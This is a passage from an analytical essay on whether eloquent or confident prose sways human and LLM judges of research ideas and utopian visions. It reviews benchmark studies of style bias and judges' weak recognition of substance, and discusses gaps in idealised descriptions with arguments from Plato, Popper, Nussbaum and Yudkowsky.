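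### Fifteen versions of the same idea

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called SciStyleBench that meets most of these requirements. They took the research ideas behind 600 papers from two large AI conferences, in fields from biology to economics, and used the model DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 versions of each idea.

| Kind | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
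| Reference | Identity, Paraphrase Only, Plain Core | Nothing, the phrasing, or the rhetoric (removed) |
| Style | Verbose, Grand Narrative, Overconfident, Novelty Emphasis, Application Framing | The presentation |
| Substance | Hollow, Flawed, Enriched | Support removed, logic broken, or information added |
| Mixed | Deceptive Hollow, Confident Flaw, Verbose Enriched, Ultimate Hype | Several of these at once |

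Grand Narrative is the style closest to how people usually write about ideal futures. A Grand Narrative version of the plain description of Ansel might open by announcing a new chapter in humanity's life with its machines, then give the same facts. A Deceptive Hollow version would keep the announcement but omit the facts, calling Ansel a bold, unprecedented community that has redefined the good life without mentioning tidal power, the council or the twenty-hour week.

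The judges scored every version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They scored it once with no other information, once with titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the field, and once with the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures.

The *Style Bias Index* is the average, over ideas and criteria, of

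|(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|.

The two plain scores cancel, leaving the gap between the scores for the styled version and a neutral paraphrase. The index takes the absolute value of this gap, so a judge that lowers scores for hype gets the same index as one that raises them by the same amount. Random variation also contributes to the index. If a judge's scores for a single text have a standard deviation of half a point, two of those scores will differ by about 0.56 points on average, even though the style is the same.

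The *Substance Recognition Rate* uses pairs in which one version has better substance: Enriched against Plain, Plain against Hollow, and Plain against Flawed. It is

(number of pairs with J(better) > J(worse)) / (number of pairs).

The *Adversarial Win Rate* has the same formula, but the better idea is written in plain prose and the worse one in persuasive prose. Both measures count a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives both ideas the same score can fall well below 50%.

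Across four general-purpose judges and the three settings, the average index was 0.566, the recognition rate 0.504 and the win rate 0.554. A strong idea in plain prose therefore failed to outscore a weak one in persuasive prose about 45% of the time. The judges differed so much, however, that these averages don't describe any of them well.

| Judge (average of three settings) | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
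|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Llama-3.1-8B rarely scored the better version higher. Without it, the averages improve to 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, was the best at recognising substance, but style moved its scores more than twice as far as those of Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model was steady but missed more than half of the differences in substance, possibly because it gave many versions the same score. When given the fixed pool of papers, OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write scientific reviews, had a style index of only 0.078, but its recognition rate and win rate were both zero.

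Style affected clarity scores most, by 1.185 points, which is legitimate because a clarity score should depend on the writing. The effect of 0.702 points on feasibility is harder to defend, since a change of tone doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. For a vision, the matching criterion is plausibility. The index doesn't show whether grand language made the ideas seem more or less feasible, and either is possible. The letters from 2050 made a good future seem less likely to human readers.

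Giving the judges reading material did not reliably help. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given the 50 relevant papers, its style index fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its recognition rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40.

Contest organisers care more about which entries reach the top than about small differences in score. Ji and colleagues restyled all 600 ideas in the same way, ranked them again and compared the result with the plain ranking. The restyling changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30, or nearly five ideas out of 30. Some of this turnover would probably occur even if a judge scored the same texts twice. But real contests mix lyrical and plain entries, so style could change the top places more than it did here, where every idea got the same treatment.

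Human annotators judged that 92.5% of 240 rewrites had kept the scientific substance, according to the paper's table (the text gives 93.1% of 320). The rate was 97.5% for simple paraphrases, 90% for Grand Narrative and 87.5% for Ultimate Hype. The more rhetorical rewrites altered the content more often, which is also a problem with the lyrical Ansel. Some of the measured style bias must therefore be a response to changed content. Ji and colleagues also count the extra detail in Verbose as style, although in a vision, extra detail about the world would be substance.

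None of the six judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and four are small, with eight billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Research ideas are also easier to check than utopias. A judge can compare a proposed method with similar methods, but it has little to compare with a description of life in 2060, so style may have more influence on how it rates utopias. Style could also have less influence, if a judge discounts grand language as normal for a utopia.

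### Confident wording

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used more capable judges and longer texts. They sampled 504 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper. For example, a task that "is challenging" in one original "appears challenging" in the hedged version. Six LLM reviewers then read one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10.

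| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Same score | Average scores (confident / hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

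All six reviewers favoured the confident versions, giving them the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged ones. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. If a tie counts as half a win, the confident version won 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer and 56% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure happens to match the rough estimate for lyrical prose and human raters.

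Most of the gap seems to come from a penalty for hedging. The original papers contained about 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions and changed little else, scores fell with all three models they tested. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

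Hedging may not be only a matter of style. A hedge normally signals that the author is less sure, which gives readers a reason to think the evidence is weaker. For example, "Most people would probably live to about 95" describes a less certain future than "Most people live to about 95". But authors differ in how readily they hedge, and none of them has evidence from 2060, so a judge that penalises hedges will penalise the more candid authors.

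The choice of vocabulary made much less difference. Claude Opus 5 wrote two more versions of each paper, one with the vocabulary and phrasing typical of native writers of English and one with those typical of non-native writers. Both were grammatical. The native-style version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native-style version, and no reviewer showed a significant preference. The versions were different enough to tell apart. When the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, those three favoured the native-style version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. Even without that instruction, the reviewers praised the presentation of the native-style papers more often, but this hardly affected their overall ratings. They avoided the halo effect here, unlike the students who watched the warm and cold lecturer.

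A judge can agree closely with people and still strongly prefer confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human reviewers' scores best, with an alignment of 0.882, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers. It also had the strongest preference for the confident versions. The usual check against human ratings would therefore not have revealed this preference, possibly because human reviewers also like confident prose.

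### Formatting and length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five language models judge pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. Each model's score was the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown every time. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

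Markdown may simply be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is uncertain because it rests on only 60 judgments, but its range of roughly 44% to 70% is still below the rates of those four models.

Formatting is different from eloquence, since a vision full of headings and bullet points can be dreary and a moving one usually has neither. A judge with this preference might well have rated the bulleted status reports from the climate study above the letters. The result shows that a judge can have a strong preference about presentation that people barely share, but it is weak evidence of how the same judge would respond to beautiful sentences.

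A preference for length is more likely to help lyrical prose than plain prose. Soumik also paired answers with versions that were nearly three times as long but added no new facts. On the same scale, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter text. The lyrical description of Ansel is about a third longer than the plain one, so a judge that preferred it might be responding only to its length.

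### Literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how language models rate style when the text stops making sense. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three short sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate the literary quality of increasingly far-fetched variations out of 10. These added elements such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere or technical jargon. The models gave high ratings even to near-gibberish such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", including when their reasoning features were switched on.

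Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate the argument. The nonsense changed their verdicts, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Ornate phrases in a vision could therefore shift a judge's opinion of the world it describes, in a direction that is hard to predict. That would do more harm than a high mark for literary quality alone.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, accepted that this can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. The Doctor Fox lecture partly supports him, since professionals gave good feedback on a talk full of invented words. To settle the question, people would have to rate Heilig's sentences too. Most readers would probably notice that a haemorrhaging corpus means nothing, but they might miss similar nonsense in smoother prose.

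Publishing such a test can also spoil it. After Heilig described a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them.

### Predictable stories

An LLM judge might share the human bias towards text that is easy to read. For a language model, easy text is text whose next words it can predict well. If judges prefer such text, stock phrases about gleaming cities and restored forests would raise a vision's score because they are familiar.

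Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this preference in two families of small models. They compared each raw model with the versions produced by successive stages of the training that turns it into an assistant. The trained versions wrote more predictable stories than the raw models. When scored by a model from the other family, their stories had 7% to 9% less surprise per word in one family and about 24% less in the other.

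Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. Each version compared 200 pairs of very short stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how its choices depended on predictability when length was held constant. When the question was which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. The models are also far smaller than those people would normally use to rate visions of the future.

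Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When asked which text was "better", every judge reliably chose a story over the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", none of the trained judges did so reliably, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The trained judges seemed to treat "creative" as meaning "strange", which would also fit Heilig's results. An LLM judge might therefore interpret "creatively" in the Iowa State rubric in a way the organisers did not intend.

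In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check answers about images. They found that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how far it misled the judges.

### Judges that miss the substance

A judge that ignored style would still need to recognise quality to judge well, and current models are often poor at this even when there is little in the style to distract them.

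*Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. All the texts are grammatical and factually sound, and the two in each pair are of broadly similar length, but trained annotators found one clearly more creative, stylish or moving. Fourteen LLM judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models agreed 52.7% of the time. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring averaged about 65% across both languages. The 81.8% in the paper's abstract is the result for one of these three on the English texts.

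This benchmark tests taste in writing, so it does not show whether judges can recognise a good world. But it complicates the idea that LLM judges share the human weakness for fine prose. They respond to style, yet they often fail to pick the writing that people admire. A vision of the future that appeals to an LLM judge may therefore not appeal to human readers.

Baig and colleagues come closer to testing substance. The same model wrote all 92 pairs of AI safety proposals using the same procedure, so differences in style are unlikely to explain much of the judges' low agreement with researchers. In every pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the other 18 models agreed between 41% and 59% of the time. The estimate for experienced researchers is 77%. With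 so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing.

Some of the judges' errors came from how the proposals were presented. Swapping the order of a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told the judges not to focus on how well the proposals answered it, but 42% of the models' justifications for these pairs relied mainly on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Contests for written visions of the future also have briefs, and an LLM judge might choose the entry that follows the brief most closely over the one that describes the best world.

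The models' judgments of novelty also correlated with the expert researchers' preferences, but had almost no bearing on which proposal the models chose. When Baig and colleagues separately asked five of the models which proposal was more novel, the answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but their correlations with the models' own preferences were close to zero or slightly negative.

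A commenter on Baig and colleagues' forum post objected that both the researchers and the models had put in too little effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote few words and could not search the web. Fable 5's accuracy did rise with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, and it was the only model to improve consistently.

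Experts also find this hard. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% figure applies to clear cases selected after the discussions. Visions of the future may offer fewer clear cases, since people want such different utopias.

A model that does well on one task of this kind may not do well on another. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a separate benchmark of choices in research and engineering projects. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, picking the right option in both display orders 59.7% of the time. The same model scored 48% on Baig and colleagues' proposals, even though that benchmark is more lenient because it averages over the two orders.

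Elo points allow a rough comparison between the effects of substance and style. Researchers prefer the better proposal in Baig and colleagues' pairs 77% of the time, which equals a gap of about 210 points. For Fable 5, the gap is only about 70. Replacing hedged wording with confident wording raised papers' ratings by about 120 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and about 40 with GPT-5.5. These are different models doing different tasks, and the hedged papers were far more cautious than normal scientific prose. Still, if LLM judges treat visions similarly, a difference in tone could affect their ratings as much as a difference in quality that experts consider clear.

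## How much a description reveals about the world it describes

A rater reading a vision of 2060 knows only the facts about that world that its author chose, and nobody can go there to find out the rest. By contrast, a mathematician checking a proof has everything they need on the page, and anyone can look up the answer to a factual question. Even the AI safety proposals that language models struggled to judge can be tested by carrying them out.

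Occasionally the text alone is enough to show that a vision fails. In one of the Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski says he would like to live in a virgin mountain forest, on a lake shore, at the corner of Madison Avenue and the Champs-Élysées, in a small tidy town. He calls himself a utopian because the place contradicts itself. Most visions have less obvious flaws, usually in what the author left out.

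### Gaps and asserted results

Any description fits many different worlds. The plain account of Ansel mentions an elected council. That is true of an Ansel where anyone can stand for election, of one where a single party picks the candidates, and of one where the company that built the machines ignores the council when it likes. A careful rater would consider all of these and weight each by its probability. The fair score for a description D is then

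score(D) = Σ p(w | D) × V(w),

where V(w) is how good world w is and p(w | D) is the chance that a world matching the description would turn out to be w. Suppose the three Ansels are worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and are equally likely. The fair score is about 0.47, but a reader who pictures only the first one gives 0.9. The author has gained 0.43 without writing a word.

Readers have reason to fill gaps in a description favourably, since people in conversation assume that a speaker who praises a town would have mentioned it if the town were a tyranny. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) relies on this assumption. Its narrator describes a joyful summer festival, invites readers to imagine the city's other details as they like, and then reveals, without contradicting the description of the festival, that the happiness of Omelas depends on the misery of one child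 locked in a basement.

Filling the gaps in a description with favourable guesses is more likely to mislead raters when few of the possible worlds are good. Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome* (2025) compares reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an island, which is easier if the island is large and visible, and argues that the voyage will be very hard. If few futures are nearly ideal, most ways of completing a vague description will produce one that falls short. That future may still be pleasant, since Forethought's standard is very high.

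Authors can also fill a gap with a result. "Everyone in Ansel is fulfilled" is worded as a fact about the town, but raters were supposed to reach that conclusion independently, and they can't work out anything further from it. "Any resident can call a vote to switch the machines off" describes an arrangement, so a reader can work out what might follow, including what happens if a majority switches off a machine that keeps a few people alive.

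Philosophers often stipulate results, for instance when they ask whether a world of happy people could still lack something. The winning utopia in Karnofsky's survey also ended with a stipulated result. A rater can accept the stipulation and score how good such a world would be, but it is a mistake to credit the world's arrangements with the result. An author who writes that people work twenty hours a week and are happy has not shown that the short week makes them happy.

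### A valley with no politics

Here is a warmer vision than either version of Ansel, about an invented valley called Hallin:

> By 2070 nobody in Hallin remembers locking a door. The Stewards look after the water, the grain and the clinics, so quietly that small children think bread comes from the morning. The old quarrels are over. At dusk the whole valley sits down at one long table under the walnut trees, and no one goes home hungry or lonely.

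Most readers would probably like to visit. But the passage is equally true of two very different valleys.

| Phrase | A good Hallin | A bad Hallin |
|---|---|---|
| "The Stewards look after the water" | Voters choose the Stewards every two years | The Stewards pick their own successors and can cut off a family's supply |
| "The old quarrels are over" | A court divided the disputed land and both sides accepted it | The losing side left in lorries in 2051 |
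| "The whole valley sits down at one long table" | People come when they want company | The Stewards keep a list of who stays away |
| "No one goes home hungry or lonely" | Food and friends are plentiful | Anyone who complains of loneliness has to leave |

Rewriting a description in flat prose would leave its gaps in place, so they are a matter of substance, not appeal. Warm prose can still make readers less likely to notice them. Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story circled fewer false notes in it, and missing facts are harder to spot than false ones.

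A few questions bring the gaps into view:

- Who makes the decisions, how did they get the job, and how can other people remove them?
- What happens to someone who objects, refuses to take part or wants to leave?
- Who owns the things that everybody depends on?
- Who does the unpleasant work, and why do they agree to do it?
- Which people never appear?
- What produces each good result, and what happens when it fails?

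The plain description of Ansel partly answers the first question, since residents elect the council and can call a vote. It doesn't specify who owns the tidal plant or what the losers of a vote can do. The longer passage about Hallin is arguably more charming, but it answers none of the questions and tells the reader less about how the society works.

Omitting these points doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Sixty words are too few to describe a political system, and some authors leave the politics open because they want future people to decide it. A fair rater would therefore accept that Hallin might be either of the two valleys in the table, and give it a middling score with high uncertainty. That response doesn't come naturally after reading a paragraph about supper under the walnut trees.

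### Essays by AI executives

The gaps in real visions are usually less sinister. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a short essay called *The Intelligence Age*. It includes the prediction that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Taken literally, this means that the worst life in the future could be better than the best life today:

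min(future lives) > max(present lives).

Few claims about how good a society could be are stronger than Altman's, but his sentence describes only a result. It leaves open who would own the AI systems and how the wealth would reach someone with nothing to sell. The word "can" also makes it difficult to hold Altman to the prediction. Some of what the luckiest people enjoy today cannot go to everyone, because only one family can own a particular house on a headland.

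Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, argues that the words "shared" and "everyone" in the sentence address the worry about inequality before anyone has raised it. The sentence describes the AI as doing the work and "we" as receiving the benefits. Although its verbs express only possibility, its confident tone makes the outcome seem likely.

The same study covers 14 texts by seven technology executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences by the beliefs they expressed. The two most common beliefs were that technology will bring a much better or even utopian world, and that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Ten of the 14 texts contained both. The writers often acknowledged risks, but frequently to introduce a proposal for more technology.

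Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Altman's essay with "Machines of Loving Grace" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which came first on UtopiaBench. Barkett finds four moves in both. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AI as the next step in human history, they mention risks without letting them alter the forecast, and they describe a future that needs companies like theirs without discussing revenue, investors or competitors. Other ways of governing AI, or of developing it at another pace, "simply do not appear". Reading Hallin as Barkett reads these essays would mean asking who employs its author.

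The two analysts disagree about Amodei's essay. Barkett argues that his opening worries about sounding like a prophet only make his later prophecies more credible. Pérez-Urbina views the essay more favourably, placing it among those whose writers temper their optimism by denying that progress is inevitable and by proposing solutions that aren't mainly technical. On this point Pérez-Urbina seems closer to the text. Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, and he says that democracy tends to spread, "if not inevitably". Raters can dispute these claims, unlike Altman's sentence.

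Both studies examine what executives wrote without measuring how readers responded. They show that prominent visions often assert results and leave out alternatives, but not that these features raise a vision's score.

### The case for trusting appeal

A rater who ignored how a text feels would lose some information. How good a society is depends partly on what daily life is like, which a list of institutions doesn't convey. Two towns could have the same constitution, incomes and life expectancy, while people in only one of them were bored and wary of their neighbours. If a reader enjoys the thought of walking down to the sea at ninety-five, that is a reasonable first sign that they would enjoy doing it.

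The appeal of a description is only a first sign of whether its world would be good to live in, because what is enjoyable to read about is often not what is enjoyable to live through. A siege makes a more gripping chapter than an idle Sunday, but nearly everybody would rather live through the Sunday. A scene is also too brief to show how its pleasures would hold up with repetition. The first supper under the walnut trees sounds delightful, but the three-hundredth with the same company may not be.

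The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a more ambitious argument in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She defends a view of ethics on which people understand a situation partly through their emotions and by attending to the particular people in it, and she holds that nobody can fully state this view without forms of writing usually considered literary. In a 1983 passage quoted in *Refusing to make any simplifying theoretical statements*, a post on the blog The Floating Library, she argues that a novel can show how complicated life is by not simplifying it, while the style of plain theoretical prose can suggest that life is simple even when its author says otherwise. A plain paraphrase would therefore lose part of the novel's claim.

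If Nussbaum is right, a style-only rewrite is sometimes impossible, because removing a vision's literary form also removes some of its substance. A test that attributed the whole drop in ratings to lost rhetorical appeal would then overstate how far wording misleads people. Nussbaum also denies that different good things can be measured on a single scale, so she would have doubts about any benchmark that gives a world one score.

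In a review of Nussbaum's *Love's Knowledge*, Aoudjit (1995) objects that readers understand a text through their own problems and culture, so they may not take from it what the writer put in. Nussbaum had already answered that the author's sense of life sets a standard for reading the work correctly. This standard could show whether a reader has understood Hallin's author, but not whether the author is right about Hallin. Aoudjit also argues that attention to particular people suits intimate relationships, while public life needs formal principles of justice and rights. This objection is serious for visions of the future, since most of them are about how a whole society should live.

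Nussbaum's argument also doesn't support every kind of fine writing. Her model is the late novels of Henry James, which are difficult and morally ambiguous. Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts that literary form matters to ethics but disputes the preference for James. That dispute doesn't change the qualities Nussbaum admires, which are attention to conflict and to awkward individuals. The passage about Hallin has neither, so "The old quarrels are over" is bad writing by her standard.

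A third argument is that concrete scenes expose faults. Aguirre made a version of it when he said that putting a character in a self-driving car forces the author to decide who owns the car. Scenes can also expose faults to the reader. In an essay that Yudkowsky quotes, George Orwell calls the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels* dreary after reading how they choose mates on eugenic principles and seem almost glad to die, though their life without quarrels or disorder would sound ideal on a list. *Serious Stories*, which *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* quotes, claims that every utopia is somewhere "you wouldn't actually want to live". If so, writers have unintentionally exposed faults in their own utopias for centuries.

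A scene shows only what happens in it, so a writer who sets every scene at the long table never has to explain who is missing. Scenes are much better evidence when someone other than the author chooses them, for example by asking for a day in the life of a person who voted against the Stewards.

Finally, good prose might be a sign of good thinking, because people who have worked out how their world functions should find it easier to explain clearly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) offers weak support. When literary experts assessed very short stories, they agreed most about the two by an expert author, and the study links writing expertise to coherence. However, the experts could agree and still be wrong, and a story a few lines long is far easier to make coherent than an imagined economy.

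Good prose is also a weaker sign of good thought than it was when writing well took skill and time that careless thinkers were less likely to put in. A language model can now polish a bad idea as easily as a good one, as Ji and colleagues did deliberately when they wrote impressive versions of research ideas with the support removed. The argument that good prose reflects good thought holds up best for clarity in the narrow sense. A clear description of Hallin's government makes its flaws easy to see, while a beautiful description may leave the government out.

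### The cook, the doctor and the clean canvas

The oldest attack on rhetorical appeal is in Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates tells Polus that rhetoric is a kind of flattery, which aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He compares it to cookery. A cook pretends to know which foods are good for the body, and if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of boys, the doctor would starve. Socrates later predicts that an Athenian court would judge him as children would judge a doctor prosecuted by a cook.

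The argument has three parts: what pleases people can differ from what is good for them, the cook has a knack for pleasing but can't explain why any dish is healthy, and the jury can judge only by its own pleasure. The second part applies directly to asserted results, because an author who writes that everyone is fulfilled but can't say what makes them so is in the cook's position.

The third part is a claim about the jury, and it may be false. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures show that adult raters respond to evidence and argument as well as to style. The comparison with food is also less damaging than it looks. Taste has little to do with whether a meal is healthy, but a lot to do with whether someone would want to eat it every day for life, and a utopia is more like the second case. Awkwardly for Plato, he makes his case against pleasing speech with a funny, vivid story, and people remember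 the argument because of the cook.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) argues that Plato was himself swayed by beauty. He says Plato designs his ideal city as an artist composes a picture, and that such artists want a clean canvas. In the *Republic*, the philosophers clean it by sending everyone over the age of ten out of the city and raising the remaining children themselves. A plan in which everything fits is satisfying to look at, but real people don't fit so neatly. Popper also objects on practical grounds that the planners belong to the society they want to wipe away, and that societies improve through trial and error, so a complete redesign is bound to contain mistakes that nobody has had a chance to find.

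According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, classicists accused Popper of using doubtful translations and missing the irony and literary elements in Plato's dialogues. This criticism weakens his reading of Plato more than his general point. If harmony makes a vision attractive, and leaving out dissenters is the easiest way to write a harmonious vision, then more appealing visions will tend to have less substance, which is why Hallin has one table and no arguments.

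Popper objects to something narrower than beauty in general. He grants that most people have dreams of perfection, and says that enthusiasm for them is valuable if reason, responsibility and an urge to help people keep it in check. His argument doesn't count against a beautifully written account of a town that has fixed its hospitals but still has everyday disputes. Nussbaum also has a good reply to those who would clear away the existing society and start again. Someone who had to write a story about a twelve-year-old sent out of Plato's city would see what is wrong with the plan sooner than someone reading a summary of it. Sargent (2024), in *In Defense of Utopia*, accepts that utopias can be dangerous but thinks people need them anyway, because they would lose their humanity if they lost hope and utopia.

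### Good futures that would frighten us

Plato and Popper worry that pleasant descriptions hide bad worlds. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky worries instead that a much better world would be unpleasant to read about. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A successful future should affect people today the same way, because it would be better.

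Yudkowsky tested the idea on himself when he tried to write a story set in such a future. He built its world by adding ideas that were arguably good but offended him. One was that people would keep scientific knowledge secret so that others could have the fun of discovering it, and textbooks would disappear. To his surprise, he found this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals. He realized that those proposals had been "optimized to look sober and safe and sane", with everything voluntary and nothing that would alarm nervous people.

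He doesn't conclude that shocking ideas are right. Most possible changes would make things worse, and most of those would be shocking too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 possible worlds are great improvements, and that 9 of these and 792 of the other 990 would disturb readers today. A disturbing world then has about a 1.1% chance of being a great improvement, compared with 1% for a world picked at random. Whether a world disturbs readers is therefore almost useless for judging its quality, but a jury that rejected every disturbing world would still reject 9 of the 10 great improvements.

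The argument assumes that great improvements usually disturb people, and Franklin is weak evidence for that. Some of the largest improvements since his time, such as the decline in child deaths, would have delighted him. But Karnofsky describes a similar trade-off. He thinks utopias close to the present sound like clear improvements but fail to inspire, while more radical ones sound scary.

Yudkowsky's change of heart about textbooks also has two possible explanations. He may have discovered a good idea by overcoming a prejudice, or he may have spent so long in a seductive story that he stopped noticing its faults, like Green and Brock's absorbed readers. He half suspects the second himself, since he describes a world that fits one person too well as a trap. Nussbaum's view favours the first explanation and Plato's the second, and Yudkowsky could not tell from the experience itself which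 was right.

### How much raters agree

If appeal or substance were obvious, people who read the same text would give similar ratings. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, collected agreement figures from many earlier studies. Most of them use kappa (κ), which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

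A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One study used a related measure, alpha (α), with the same end points.

| Judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two excerpts is better | Readers with a master's degree in writing | κ = 0.42 |
| Which of two excerpts is better | Ordinary readers | κ = 0.08 |
| Tests of story craft | Experts | κ = 0.27 |
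| Quality of manuscripts under review | Reviewers | κ = 0.17 |
| Whom a dark-humour meme targets | Trained annotators | κ = 0.72 |
| Whether a television scene is parody | Trained coders | α = 0.82 |

If chance agreement on the excerpts is 50%, trained readers agree about 71% of the time and ordinary readers about 54%. People agree much more easily on whether a feature is present than on whether a text is good. This is encouraging for the questions about Hallin, because two readers who rank it very differently could probably agree that the passage never mentions how to remove a Steward.

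Such omissions may be harder for language models to find, because finding one requires considering the whole text. Spangher and colleagues used 14 models, of up to 73 billion parameters, to test how well one model could convey a concept to another. Local features, such as a joke's punchline, were often already easy to convey, while features of the whole text, such as whether a story's imagined world is coherent, were more often ones that more capable models conveyed better.

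Stories are the closest of these cases to visions. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three people rated stories on six criteria. The reliability of their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 for complexity, 0.34 for empathy and only 0.29 for coherence, with a mean of 0.40. Because these figures describe the average of three raters, a single rater is less reliable still. The standard conversion is

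r = R / (3 − 2R),

which turns 0.40 into about 0.18. On the same assumptions, a contest would need about 18 readers per story to get averages with a reliability of 0.8.

Raters are also poor at noticing how little they agree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of stories for psychological depth. Their agreement was low overall, though they converged when one story was clearly better. The pairs the paper discusses range from a 4–3 split to a unanimous choice. All seven still reported high confidence in their ability to judge, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5.

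### Different values or misleading words

Raters may disagree even when none of them is making a mistake. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that disagreement is inherent in evaluating creative work and not just a result of careless rating. Disagreement is also to be expected when people rate visions of the future because, as Tomasik points out in an essay on the far future, one person's utopia may be far from utopian for another.

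Varying the reader and the wording independently separates differences in values from errors caused by wording. For example, Ada, who likes communal life, and Ben, who values privacy, could each rate two versions of Hallin with the same content but different wording.

| Rating out of 7 | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |

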